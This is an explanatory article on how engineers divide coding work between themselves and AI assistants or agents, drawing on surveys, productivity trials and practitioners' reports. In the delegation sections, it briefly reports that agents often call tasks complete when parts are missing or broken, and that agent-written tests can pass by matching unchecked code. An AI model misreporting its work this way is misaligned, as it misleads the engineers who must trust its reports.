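# Where AI coding assistants help most, and where engineers still have to judge for themselves

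## The tools and the decisions engineers make

An AI coding assistant is a tool that helps people write, explain or review software. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Much of that training text was computer code, so the same program can draft a letter or a working web page. Software engineers use assistants to learn unfamiliar technologies, try out ideas, look for faults and write code.

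Besides writing code, engineers decide what to build, how to divide it into parts, which risks to accept, and when the result is good enough to release to the public. A machine can check some of these decisions in seconds, but others have no answer that can be checked that way, so somebody has to choose and accept the consequences. Much of the disagreement about coding assistants arises because people are thinking of different kinds of decisions.

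### From finishing a line to finishing a job

The simplest assistants suggest the rest of the line or the next few lines as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts with a keystroke or keeps typing. With a chat assistant, the engineer describes a problem and gets back an explanation or a piece of code, but still has to paste the code into the project, run it and report what went wrong.

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and works through many steps by itself before returning a result. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines it as a language model combined with a harness, the ordinary software around the model that lets it do more than produce text. In the paper's survey of 242 people in August and September 2026, 66% used chat assistants for software development and 59% used agents that run in a terminal, the text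 window where engineers type commands. The sample was self-selected and mostly German, so the figures are rough, but agents have clearly come into use alongside chat assistants without replacing them.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how one widely used agent gathers context, takes action, verifies the result and repeats. For example, an engineer might ask it to fix some failing tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, searches the project for the relevant files, reads and edits those files, and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent uses the new error message in its next attempt. An assistant that can read only the open file cannot do this, because the cause of a fault is often in another file.

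The engineer can interrupt the agent at any point, or start it in a mode where it explores the project and proposes a plan without changing the code. The engineer can easily undo the agent's edits to files, but can't undo a command that has already altered a live database.

The loop usually ends when the model judges that it has finished, and the engineer then looks at the work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an alternative in which the engineer sets a condition beforehand, such as a score of 90 on a standard measure of web page quality within five tries. Each time the agent is about to stop, a separate model checks the condition and sends the agent back if the page falls short. This works well for a checkable task, one where a test, a compiler (the program that translates code for the machine and rejects code that breaks the language's rules) or a quick inspection can show whether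 the result is right. It works badly when nobody can write the condition down.

### A like button, from request to release

Anthropic's guide uses a like button as its example of a small job for an agent. Adding one to a website where people publish recipes, for instance, would require a surprising number of decisions.

Product taste is the ability to tell what is worth building and what will be good to use. For example, somebody at the company asks for a way for readers to show that they like a recipe. Readers may mostly want to find the recipe again next week, in which case a "save" button would serve them better. A public count might also discourage new cooks, whose recipes would sit at zero for months. The company could build a prototype, which is software made to answer a question and then thrown away, and watch twenty people use it. That would show what readers do with the button, but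 someone would still have to decide how much the feelings of new cooks matter.

If the company goes ahead, an engineer has to decide which part of the system stores the likes and how the other parts can use it. Each recipe page could hold a single number that goes up by one at every press, which is quick and simple. Or a separate part could record every like, with the reader, recipe and date, and count the records when a page needs a total. The records take more space and work, but they let readers withdraw a like and make it possible to show them everything they have liked. If the company keeps only totals, it can't later recover who gave the likes.

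This is a question of architecture, meaning how a system is divided into parts and the rules for how they interact, both of which are hard to change later. A test can measure how fast each design runs with a million likes, but it can't determine whether the company will want that list in two years. Engineering judgement means choosing between technical options when no test settles which is right, and taking responsibility for the choice.

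In a design review, an engineer writes down the plan before anyone writes code, and a colleague looks for flaws in it. The colleague might ask what happens to a reader's likes when the reader closes their account. At this stage, the engineer can fix any gap in the plan by writing one paragraph.

The agent is well suited to the next step, building the feature. The button appears under each recipe. One press raises the count by one, and a second press lowers it again. A visitor without an account sees an invitation to sign in. Tests can check each of these behaviours, so the agent can keep revising its code until every test passes. However, if nobody had decided what a second press should do, the agent's code would settle it by default, and a test the agent wrote to match that code would still pass.

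In code review, engineers critique a finished change before the team merges it into the shared code. Tests can show whether the change breaks existing behaviour that they cover, but whether it belongs in the shared code in its present form is often a matter of judgment. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the company's newest public model, lists duplicating existing code instead of consolidating it as a behaviour to watch for in coding agents. A search can find two similar passages, but whether to combine them depends on whether they will change together, which engineers have to guess.

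Finally, the company releases the button to 5% of its readers and uses monitoring tools to count the errors. A person has to decide how many errors are too many. A month later, the company finds that 4% of readers press the button. Whether that is good or bad news depends on why the company wanted the button.

### Understanding a choice, or being spared it

Two engineers might face the same decision about how to store the likes. One asks the assistant for both designs, asks what each would make difficult later, argues with the answers and settles on the separate records. The other types "add a like button" and accepts the resulting code, which also uses separate records and could be identical to the first engineer's.

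Two engineers can submit the same code but differ in how well they understand it. One knows what the design assumes and has some chance of noticing when the assumption fails. The other has delegated the choice to the assistant, accepting its result without working it out. A reviewer who reads only the code can't tell which happened and has to ask the engineer.

None of this makes delegation a vice. Nobody needs to work out the curve of the button's corners. At the far end lies vibe coding, which leaves both the code and its internal design to the assistant, usually without reading the code, and for a toy or a prototype that may be perfectly sensible. The trouble starts when the thing delegated was a decision that somebody has to answer for. Ververs and colleagues studied the 2025 writings of four well-known programmers who had taken up agents early, and found that all four let agents draft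 specifications and suggest alternatives while keeping decisions about architecture for themselves. All four also held themselves responsible for the outcome, whoever had written the code. (The survey that followed, in 2026, found people sharing more of the work with agents and just as unwilling to share the blame.)

Engineers disagree about how closely they need to examine their code. Paxton (2026) argues in *What Remains of Software Engineering* that engineers in many fields can now get good results while rarely looking at a line of code, and that human inspection of every line is increasingly a waste of time. In remarks that Willison (2026) collected, Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, called the results astonishing when the person using the tools can understand and direct the code, but was terrified by programmers who release code they have neither looked at nor understood.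 Their views overlap, since Paxton still wants a person to validate the direction of each change and to decide what to build and how it fits together. The engineer who typed "add a like button" meets neither standard. Some engineers use the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between how well people understand their software and how well their work requires them to understand it.

### What agents can do in late 2026

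The usual measure of a model's capability is its time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully about half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of hard enough tasks.

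*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, which would take five hours to fifty. The old and new figures therefore roughly agree, even though METR has since added much longer tasks.

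Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the strongest model the company sells to the public. By Anthropic's account, the model works for days on loosely defined engineering problems and can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. It scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of coding by agents, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before release, the model helped Anthropic's engineers move software from one technical foundation to another in cases where this had been infeasible.

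Judgement has lagged behind. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. This is probably partly because models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to apply where a computer can check for success.

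Not everyone sees the gap. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who credits Fable 5 with judgement and taste that earlier models lacked. Paxton, writing months later, thinks agents will take over the execution of well-described tasks but still need help with judgement and "truly struggle" with taste. Cherny uses these models all day and also works for the company that sells them. METR's result favours Paxton's view, though designing an evaluation of AI is much harder than designing a like button.

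Engineers often date the current era of AI coding from November 2025. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, singles out Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code harness, and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people two weeks to try it. (Fowler also places OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in that month, but the OpenAI models Willison recorded at the time were GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.) The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, put the change a few weeks later, saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

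A modest improvement in a coding agent can feel like a sudden change, partly because errors compound over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a hundred-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a small gain in reliability can turn a tool that usually fails at long jobs into one that usually succeeds. This is also a reason to check the date of any experiment with coding assistants, since its results may not apply to newer tools.

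### Trials and practitioners' reports

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses the assistant or on which tasks. If engineers chose for themselves, they would use it on the jobs that suit it, and the comparison would overstate its benefits. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers believed the tools had made them faster, so impressions of time saved that aren't backed by measurement deserve some suspicion.

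A trial of this kind can show that the assistant caused a difference in what the researchers measured, for those people, tasks and models, but not whether it affected anything else, such as how well the developers understood the code afterwards. The results can also be unreliable. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original study and 4% less for new recruits, and both confidence intervals included zero. METR doesn't trust either estimate, because between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted to holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The true gain is probably larger than the estimates, but its size is unknown.

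One way around this is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI. The task was also very easy to check, because results could be scored by timing the program.

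Practitioners' reports are engineers' accounts of their own work. In March 2026 Willison described how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had used an agent to speed up Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old software for filling in web page templates. About 120 automated experiments led to 93 recorded changes and a 53% gain in speed, with 974 existing tests to guard against breakage. A report like this proves that something is possible and shows how it was done, and anyone can inspect the code. But it can't show how often the same approach fails, because people seldom write about their failed attempts.

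Ververs and colleagues chose their four programmers by criteria that are useful to anyone reading such accounts. The programmers described real software that others could often examine, included what went wrong, had no ties to the companies selling the tools, and had made their reputations before coding agents existed. Reports that meet these criteria matter most for decisions that are hard to study in trials. For example, a trial of the two ways to store likes would have to assign them to companies at random and then wait years for the drawbacks of each to appear.

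## Deciding which work to give to the assistant

An engineer who gives a task to an assistant still has to describe it, check the result and deal with any faults the check misses. For some tasks this takes far less time than doing the work by hand, and for others it takes more. In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, Lalit Maganti (2026) suggests telling them apart by asking how well you know what you want and whether anyone can check the result. Maganti drew these questions from about 250 hours of spare-time work with coding agents on a set of tools for SQLite, a widely used database program.

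### Two questions, four tasks

Maganti's tools needed a parser, which turns a database query into a tree that other programs can work with. SQLite's language has more than 400 grammar rules, and somebody had to specify how each one maps onto the tree. The tools also needed a formatter to lay out queries neatly, a public API (the set of functions other programmers would use to work with the tools), and an overall architecture.

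| Task | Did Maganti know what was wanted? | Could anyone check the result? | How the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser rules | Yes, exactly | Yes, within a minute or two | Excellently |
| Formatter | Could describe it, but didn't know the technique | Mostly, by looking at the output | Well, with close attention |
| Public API | Yes, from experience | No, since no test measures whether an API is pleasant to use | Badly |
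| Architecture | No | No | Somewhere between unhelpful and harmful |

The public API is the most instructive of the four because the two questions have different answers there. Maganti knew what a good API looks like, but still spent several days manually fixing choices by the agent that any experienced engineer would have avoided. The agent did better on the parser rules because a rule either produces the right tree or doesn't, while an API has no such test.

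It's easy to answer "yes" to the second question too quickly, because software can pass its tests and still be wrong. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions a physicist who, while supervising a coding agent, found a physically invalid calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. Someone who didn't know the physics could reasonably have called the task finished. The answer should therefore depend on whether the check would catch the faults that matter, which depends partly on who is doing the checking.

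Most jobs contain several kinds of task. On the recipe website from the last section, displaying 12,300 likes as "12.3k" is a good task for an agent, because anyone can write down a dozen numbers and how each should look. But no test can show whether the site should display a public count at all. An engineer who treats "add a like button" as a single task has to give the same answer for both parts, so it helps to split the job before asking the questions.

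### What engineers hand over and what they keep

The survey by Ververs and colleagues shows which work other engineers think should go to a human and which to an agent. In August and September 2026, 171 users of coding agents rated who should do each of 19 kinds of work, on a five-point scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". The table gives the results for nine of them, in percent. "Human" and "agent" each include the people who chose "mainly".

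| Kind of work | Human | Both about equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway prototypes of alternative approaches | 4 | 12 | 84 |
| Carrying out mechanical refactoring and cleanup | 8 | 14 | 78 |
| Tracing code paths and summarising how parts work | 7 | 23 | 70 |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15 | 19 | 66 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a plan | 54 | 31 | 15 |
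| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Deciding when and why to refactor | 74 | 17 | 9 |
| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 |

Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, appears in the table twice. Most respondents would have the agent carry it out, and nearly as many would decide for themselves when it's needed. Testing follows the same pattern, with 66% leaving the implementing and checking mainly or wholly to the agent but 73% wanting a person to define what counts as evidence. This fits Maganti's second question well, because an agent can work towards a check indefinitely, provided that somebody has chosen one worth passing.

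Respondents were most evenly split on review, with 36% on each side and 28% in the middle. Review includes both work that has a right answer, such as finding a missing test case, and work that doesn't, such as judging whether a change makes the system harder to understand.

The survey asked who *should* do the work, so it records preferences, and people may behave differently under a deadline. The sample was also self-selected and mostly German, though the German answers differed from the others by no more than about a third of a point on the five-point scale. The 69 respondents who don't use agents were far more cautious, and only 38% of those who answered the question about prototypes would leave that work mainly to an agent.

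Respondents could also describe in their own words how they would like to work with an agent, and 154 did. Their conditions for handing over a task completely included a clear task and a result they can easily check, which are also the subjects of Maganti's questions.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that the kind of activity has a small effect on how much freedom people give their agents. We would expect a large effect if everyone sorted their work this way. They surveyed 203 agent users, also in August and September, after discarding 380 other submissions, mostly because people had answered implausibly fast. Respondents rated how independently their agents work on each of 11 activities. Testing was highest, with 53% giving agents a lot of independence, and planning was lowest, with 34%. But differences between activities explained only 2.1%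 of the variation in the ratings, while differences between people explained 27.6%.

This suggests that delegation is largely personal habit. It doesn't show that people ignore the two questions, though, because the activities are broad. "Testing" includes both confirming that a sum is right and deciding what is worth testing, so an engineer could sort every task carefully and still give it a middling score. About 70% of the variation also remained unexplained.

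### A break-even calculation

Wu and colleagues also asked why people sometimes choose to work without an agent. For 59%, one reason was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and for 38% it was that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Both answers compare two costs. Delegation saves time if

*prompting time + checking time + (chance of a missed fault × cost of that fault) < time to do it oneself.*

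Engineers make mistakes too, so the chance here is the extra chance of a fault compared with the engineer doing the work. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. The small function turns 12,300 into "12.3k", and the architecture is the design for storing likes and sharing them with the rest of the system.

| Invented numbers | Small function | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
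| Checking | 7 minutes | 3 hours |
| Extra chance of a missed fault | 2% | 20% |
| Cost of a missed fault | 60 minutes | 200 hours |
| Chance × cost | 1.2 minutes | 40 hours |
| **Total when delegating** | **11.2 minutes** | **44 hours** |
| **Doing it oneself** | **30 minutes** | **16 hours** |

Delegating the function saves about 19 minutes. The conclusion is also safe, because the extra chance of a missed fault would have to reach 33% before the saving disappeared. (Prompting and checking take 10 minutes, which leaves 20 to spare, and 20 is a third of 60.)

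Delegating the architecture takes four hours instead of sixteen if the engineer counts only the first two rows. The expected loss comes entirely from the chance of having to replace the design after other parts of the system depend on it. The break-even chance is only 6%, and nobody can estimate the true chance well enough to be sure it is lower.

The engineer could check the design more thoroughly. Suppose that checking for twelve hours instead of three lowers the extra chance of a fault to 5%. The total is then 1 + 12 + 10 = 23 hours, which is still more than 16. The engineer would also have spent almost as long understanding somebody else's design as producing one. Checking a small function takes much less time than writing it, but checking an architecture properly means thinking through most of the same problems as designing it.

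The calculation compares delegating an architectural decision with making it, and an engineer who makes it can still ask the assistant for help. Using the same invented numbers, an engineer who spends an hour asking the assistant for objections to their own design recovers that hour on average if it lowers the chance of a 200-hour mistake by half a percentage point.

People probably underestimate the checking time and the chance of missing a fault. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. 41% said agents often reported a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken. An engineer who plans seven minutes of checking for a change that turns out to touch nine files will get the wrong answer from the formula.

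The formula also leaves out what the engineer learns from doing the work. In the same survey, 51% said they sometimes work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. That benefit is hard to express in minutes, but it is a reason to do the work oneself.

### Before and during the task

Before writing a prompt, an engineer can take a minute or two to go through three steps. The first is to describe the right result in one sentence. If they can't, they don't yet know what they want and should ask the assistant for options or a prototype instead of a finished change. The second is to decide how to check the result, and to make sure the check doesn't depend on the assistant's interpretation of the request. The third is to estimate how long the task would take by hand and set a limit, perhaps a third of that time, after which they will stop prompting and take over.

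The limit matters because it is hard to stop prompting. Maganti compares it to playing a slot machine, and describes staying up late for one more attempt at tasks that were clearly a poor fit for the agent. Tiredness made the prompts vaguer, which produced worse code and led to more prompts. Maganti thinks writing the code by hand would probably have been faster at those times.

Another failure is to send everything through the agent, including work that takes seconds by hand. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, saw this at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots. Four engineers worked on six kinds of task on two days, eight weeks apart. They used an agent for half the kinds of task on the first day and for the other half on the second, which one engineer missed. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and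 14 of 21 without it.

The agent's first answers were often a good starting point. But the engineers used the agent for every correction, even to add or remove a comma, and each time it regenerated large parts of the code. The conversations grew very long, and the agent drifted away from correct intermediate solutions. An engineer who had taken the first answer and fixed the commas by hand would have kept most of the time saved.

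The agent kept up with manual work on only one kind of task, writing movement routines between every pair of a given set of positions. These routines are numerous but simple, and the positions determine what each should do. The agent did badly at tasks that required a sense of how the robot moves, such as stacking batteries. This was partly because it had no access to the simulator in which the engineers check their programs, so it couldn't check its own work and the engineers had to describe in words what they saw on the screen.

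The study is small, and the manager who graded the solutions knew which ones had involved the agent. AKE's customers don't allow their code on outside servers, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model much weaker than the best models of 2026. A stronger model would surely have finished more of the tasks, but using it for an edit as small as adding a comma would still be slow.

### Whether assistants save time

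The best-known evidence that assistants can waste time is METR's early 2025 trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that even on the "allowed" tasks, developers could work without AI whenever they expected it not to help. A developer who used AI only where it saved time should therefore have lost no time, so the slowdown is also partly evidence that developers chose the wrong work to give it.

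The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took longer with it, with a 95% confidence interval for the slowdown from 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take were quite informative, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

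The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions. If the engineer in the example rejects the small function 56% of the time and then writes it by hand, the expected time in the break-even formula rises from about 11 minutes to about 28, which removes nearly all of the saving. The comparison is rough because METR's developers often tried another prompt before giving up. All of the developers also reported modifying the code they accepted from the assistant, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

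The models in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is too. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured may have lasted longer. One engineer can't measure the effect alone, since even METR's 246 tasks gave an interval as wide as 2% to 39%. But an engineer can write down a time estimate before each task and compare it with the time taken, which will at least show which kinds of task tend to overrun.

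In METR's February 2026 update on the second trial, the confidence interval for the 18% saving among the 10 returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and the interval for the 4% saving among the 47 new developers runs from 15% less to 9% more. One developer who held back tasks said they avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, because the random assignment might force them to do it by hand.

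METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people who most disliked working without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

By late 2025, developers had firm opinions about which work to give the assistant, and TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some evidence that these opinions were right. TFD estimates that AI made tasks 6% faster across the whole sample, and 12% faster for tasks that developers had predicted in advance would be substantially shorter with AI. So the developers could pick out tasks where AI would help more than average, although the gain was still modest and the data didn't include the tasks they were surest about, which they had held back.

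Microsoft's data come from a much larger group. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the company's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team has accepted into its shared code. They used the output of colleagues who never tried either agent to estimate how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the agents. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

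Some earlier studies of coding assistants found gains that faded within months. The gain in this study didn't clearly fade. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the uncertainty intervals overlap considerably. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as though the agents had arrived in October 2025. They found a difference of about 1% in the opposite direction, which is consistent with the two groups having moved together before the agents actually arrived. Microsoft's engineers had already used older versions of Copilot for several years, so the 24% gain is on top of any gain from those.

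The study's weak point is that engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt the agents, and those who expected a busy spring may have been quicker to try them. The same problem also affects the study's finding that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. Engineers have more reasons to open a coding tool in a week full of coding, and Murphy-Hill and two colleagues treat the figure only as an association. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

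Results vary even more between whole organisations. Ververs and colleagues cite a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which productivity at least doubled in 25% of organisations and fell in 30%. Together, the measurements make it likely that agents now save experienced engineers time on average. They don't support a single figure for the saving, and an average is a poor predictor of how much time an agent will save on a particular task.

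### Whether the work was worth doing

The break-even formula compares two ways of doing a task and assumes the task is worth doing. That assumption is less safe with agents, because they are best at clear, checkable tasks, and many of those have little value.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was a threefold increase. For value, the medians on three differently worded questions ranged from a 1.4-fold to a twofold increase. METR had expected a gap of this kind. With AI, a researcher can build an interactive dashboard much faster than by hand, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

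Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the mistaken beliefs in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Epoch AI treats its own estimates of time saved as an upper limit for a similar reason. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, rather than writing the same code by hand. If an agent turns a two-day job into a one-hour job, the engineer hasn't necessarily saved two days, because they might never have done the job if it took that long.

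The gap also appears in what companies release. According to *The Customer Is the Builder*, Demirer and colleagues found in 2026 that coding tools increased commits (the individual changes developers save) by more than they increased projects or releases. The researchers also found more new applications across software marketplaces, but no corresponding rise in how much people used them.

Small extras can add up to something valuable. Maganti's tools came with editor extensions, a documentation site and a version that runs in a web browser. Maganti would probably have left out most of these without AI, but users may well care about them. The engineer can ask what would happen if nobody did the task. If the answer is "nothing much", the agent's speed is a poor reason to start, because somebody will have to maintain the result.

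### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Maganti found agents most useful for work that Maganti already understood deeply. Becker and colleagues found nearly the opposite. AI slowed their developers down more on types of work that the developers, in ratings given before each task, said they knew well, and on tasks for which they didn't need to look anything up. The evidence is only moderate, since METR collected these ratings for about half of the tasks and the subgroups are small.

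Older trials had similar results. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises one trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to an assistant raised productivity by 26% on average, but junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing.

Both could be right under the break-even formula. Familiarity favours delegation by making checking quicker and missed faults rarer, but it also makes the work quicker to do by hand, which weakens the case for delegating it. Which effect is larger depends on how much work each prompt replaces.

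Suppose a maintainer can make a small fix in 20 minutes because they know exactly which line to change. If describing the fix takes 5 minutes and checking it takes 10, delegation saves 5 minutes at best, and one failed attempt makes it slower than doing the work by hand. Now suppose the same maintainer has 400 parser rules to write, each taking 10 minutes to write by hand or 2 minutes to review. Writing them all would take about 67 hours, while reviewing them would take about 13. (These numbers are invented too, apart from the 400.) The maintainer knows the code equally well in both cases, but that knowledge makes delegation worthwhile only in the second, where there is enough routine work.

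METR's developers mostly had work of the first kind. Their tasks were short, and their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Much of what they knew wasn't written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, and the model had no access to that information. An expert can catch a mistake like removing that line, but has to spend time either explaining the background first or fixing the code afterwards.

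Better models have probably shifted the balance since then. The 10 developers who took part in both of METR's trials went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up, while still working on their own projects. When an agent gets more right on the first attempt, experts and beginners both spend less time explaining tasks and fixing its work. Maganti also used models from the end of 2025 and later. However, Maganti never wrote the parser rules without AI for comparison, and METR's developers also felt faster than they were.

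The later Microsoft study indirectly tests whether familiarity with the code affects how much an assistant helps. Among engineers who used the agents three days a week, those who had been at the company for 5 to 15 years merged about 21% more pull requests than in weeks without an agent. Both newer and longer-serving engineers gained more than that. If familiarity only increased or only reduced the benefit, the gain should have risen or fallen steadily with years at the company. But those years are only a rough measure of how well someone knows a piece of code, and the newest engineers may have been speeding up anyway as they settled in.

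Knowing the subject also doesn't mean knowing how to use the tool. At AKE, the engineer with the most robotics experience, 14 years, finished one of six tasks with the agent. A colleague with about half as much robotics experience, who used AI almost daily, finished two. Another with 10 years of experience, who rarely or never used AI, finished none. Four people are too few to conclude much from, but the results suggest that companies that give agents to senior staff may not see results in the first week.

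With unfamiliar work, the time saved can be much larger. One of METR's developers had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a developer saves or shares code, and estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. But that inexperience also made the developer less likely to notice if the result was wrong. In the formula, the time to do the task by hand and the chance of a missed fault both go up, and the engineer is guessing at both.

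Most agent users seem to be aware of this. Ververs and colleagues described two tasks and asked whether people would rather divide the work cleanly with the agent or work on it together throughout. For a familiar change with an obvious right answer, 34% of agent users preferred to work together. For an unfamiliar part of the system, where mistakes would be hard to see and the respondent would have to maintain the result, 78% did. The two descriptions differ in several ways, so the survey can't show whether people were reacting to the unfamiliar code or to the difficulty of checking it. Respondents most often described working together as asking the agent questions, in some cases about a prototype it had just built, until they understood how it worked.

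## Learning a new technology

An engineer using an unfamiliar tool may only need to finish one task with it. They may instead want to learn the tool well enough to use it without help next month, or just well enough to notice when the assistant has used it wrongly. An assistant can help very well with the first goal while doing nothing for the other two.

Lalit Maganti wanted to include an extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, in a set of SQLite tools, but had barely worked with the programming interface for extensions. Learning it would have taken a day or two before the work could start. With AI, Maganti had a working extension within an hour, according to *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*. Maganti didn't need to be an expert to check the result, since anyone can open the editor and see whether an extension works.

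The formatter has to decide where to break a long query into lines, and Maganti had never heard of Wadler-Lindig pretty printing, an established technique for this. The assistant explained the technique and pointed to the papers, and Maganti kept asking why it worked until the answer made sense. Maganti thinks this conversation replaced a day or two of reading, and says research gave the best return on time of any use of AI in the project. Maganti had to understand the technique at least roughly to judge whether the agent's formatter was heading in the right direction.

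Both savings are Maganti's own estimates, and nobody tested what Maganti remembered a month later. Maganti had also worked with parsers and interpreters before, which must have made the explanation easier to follow.

### How much to learn

In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil about when they use AI. Whether they could check the result mattered more often than the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One developer used AI only for things they already knew how to do, because otherwise they couldn't judge its output.

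Delegating only work you can check is a sensible rule, but an engineer who followed it strictly could never use an assistant on something new. One way to address this is to learn to check code before learning to write it, since checking usually takes less time to learn. An engineer can find out in an afternoon which mistakes people commonly make with a library, and can look for them long before they can write fluent code with it.

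Whether to learn more depends on how often the engineer will use the tool again. In the break-even formula from the last section, learning a tool reduces the checking time and the chance of a missed fault for every later task. If learning it properly takes eight hours and then saves 20 minutes of checking per task (both numbers are invented), the engineer recovers the learning time after 24 tasks. An engineer who expects to use the tool twice should probably let the assistant handle it, provided the result is easy to check, but one who will maintain a system built on it for two years should learn it.

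### A trial with the Trio library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when programmers use an assistant to complete tasks with a library they have never used. The library was Trio, which is for asynchronous programming in Python. An asynchronous program can start several jobs and work on one while it waits for the others. For example, a recipe page might need likes, comments and the cook's profile from three other systems. If each system takes a second to reply, requesting the data from one after another takes three seconds, and requesting it from all three at once takes about one.

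The trial had 52 participants, all of whom had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least once a week. Anthropic, which funded the work, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half reported seven or more years of coding experience.

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to each group. Everyone had instructions, starter code, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. One group also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered finding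 bugs, reading code and understanding concepts.

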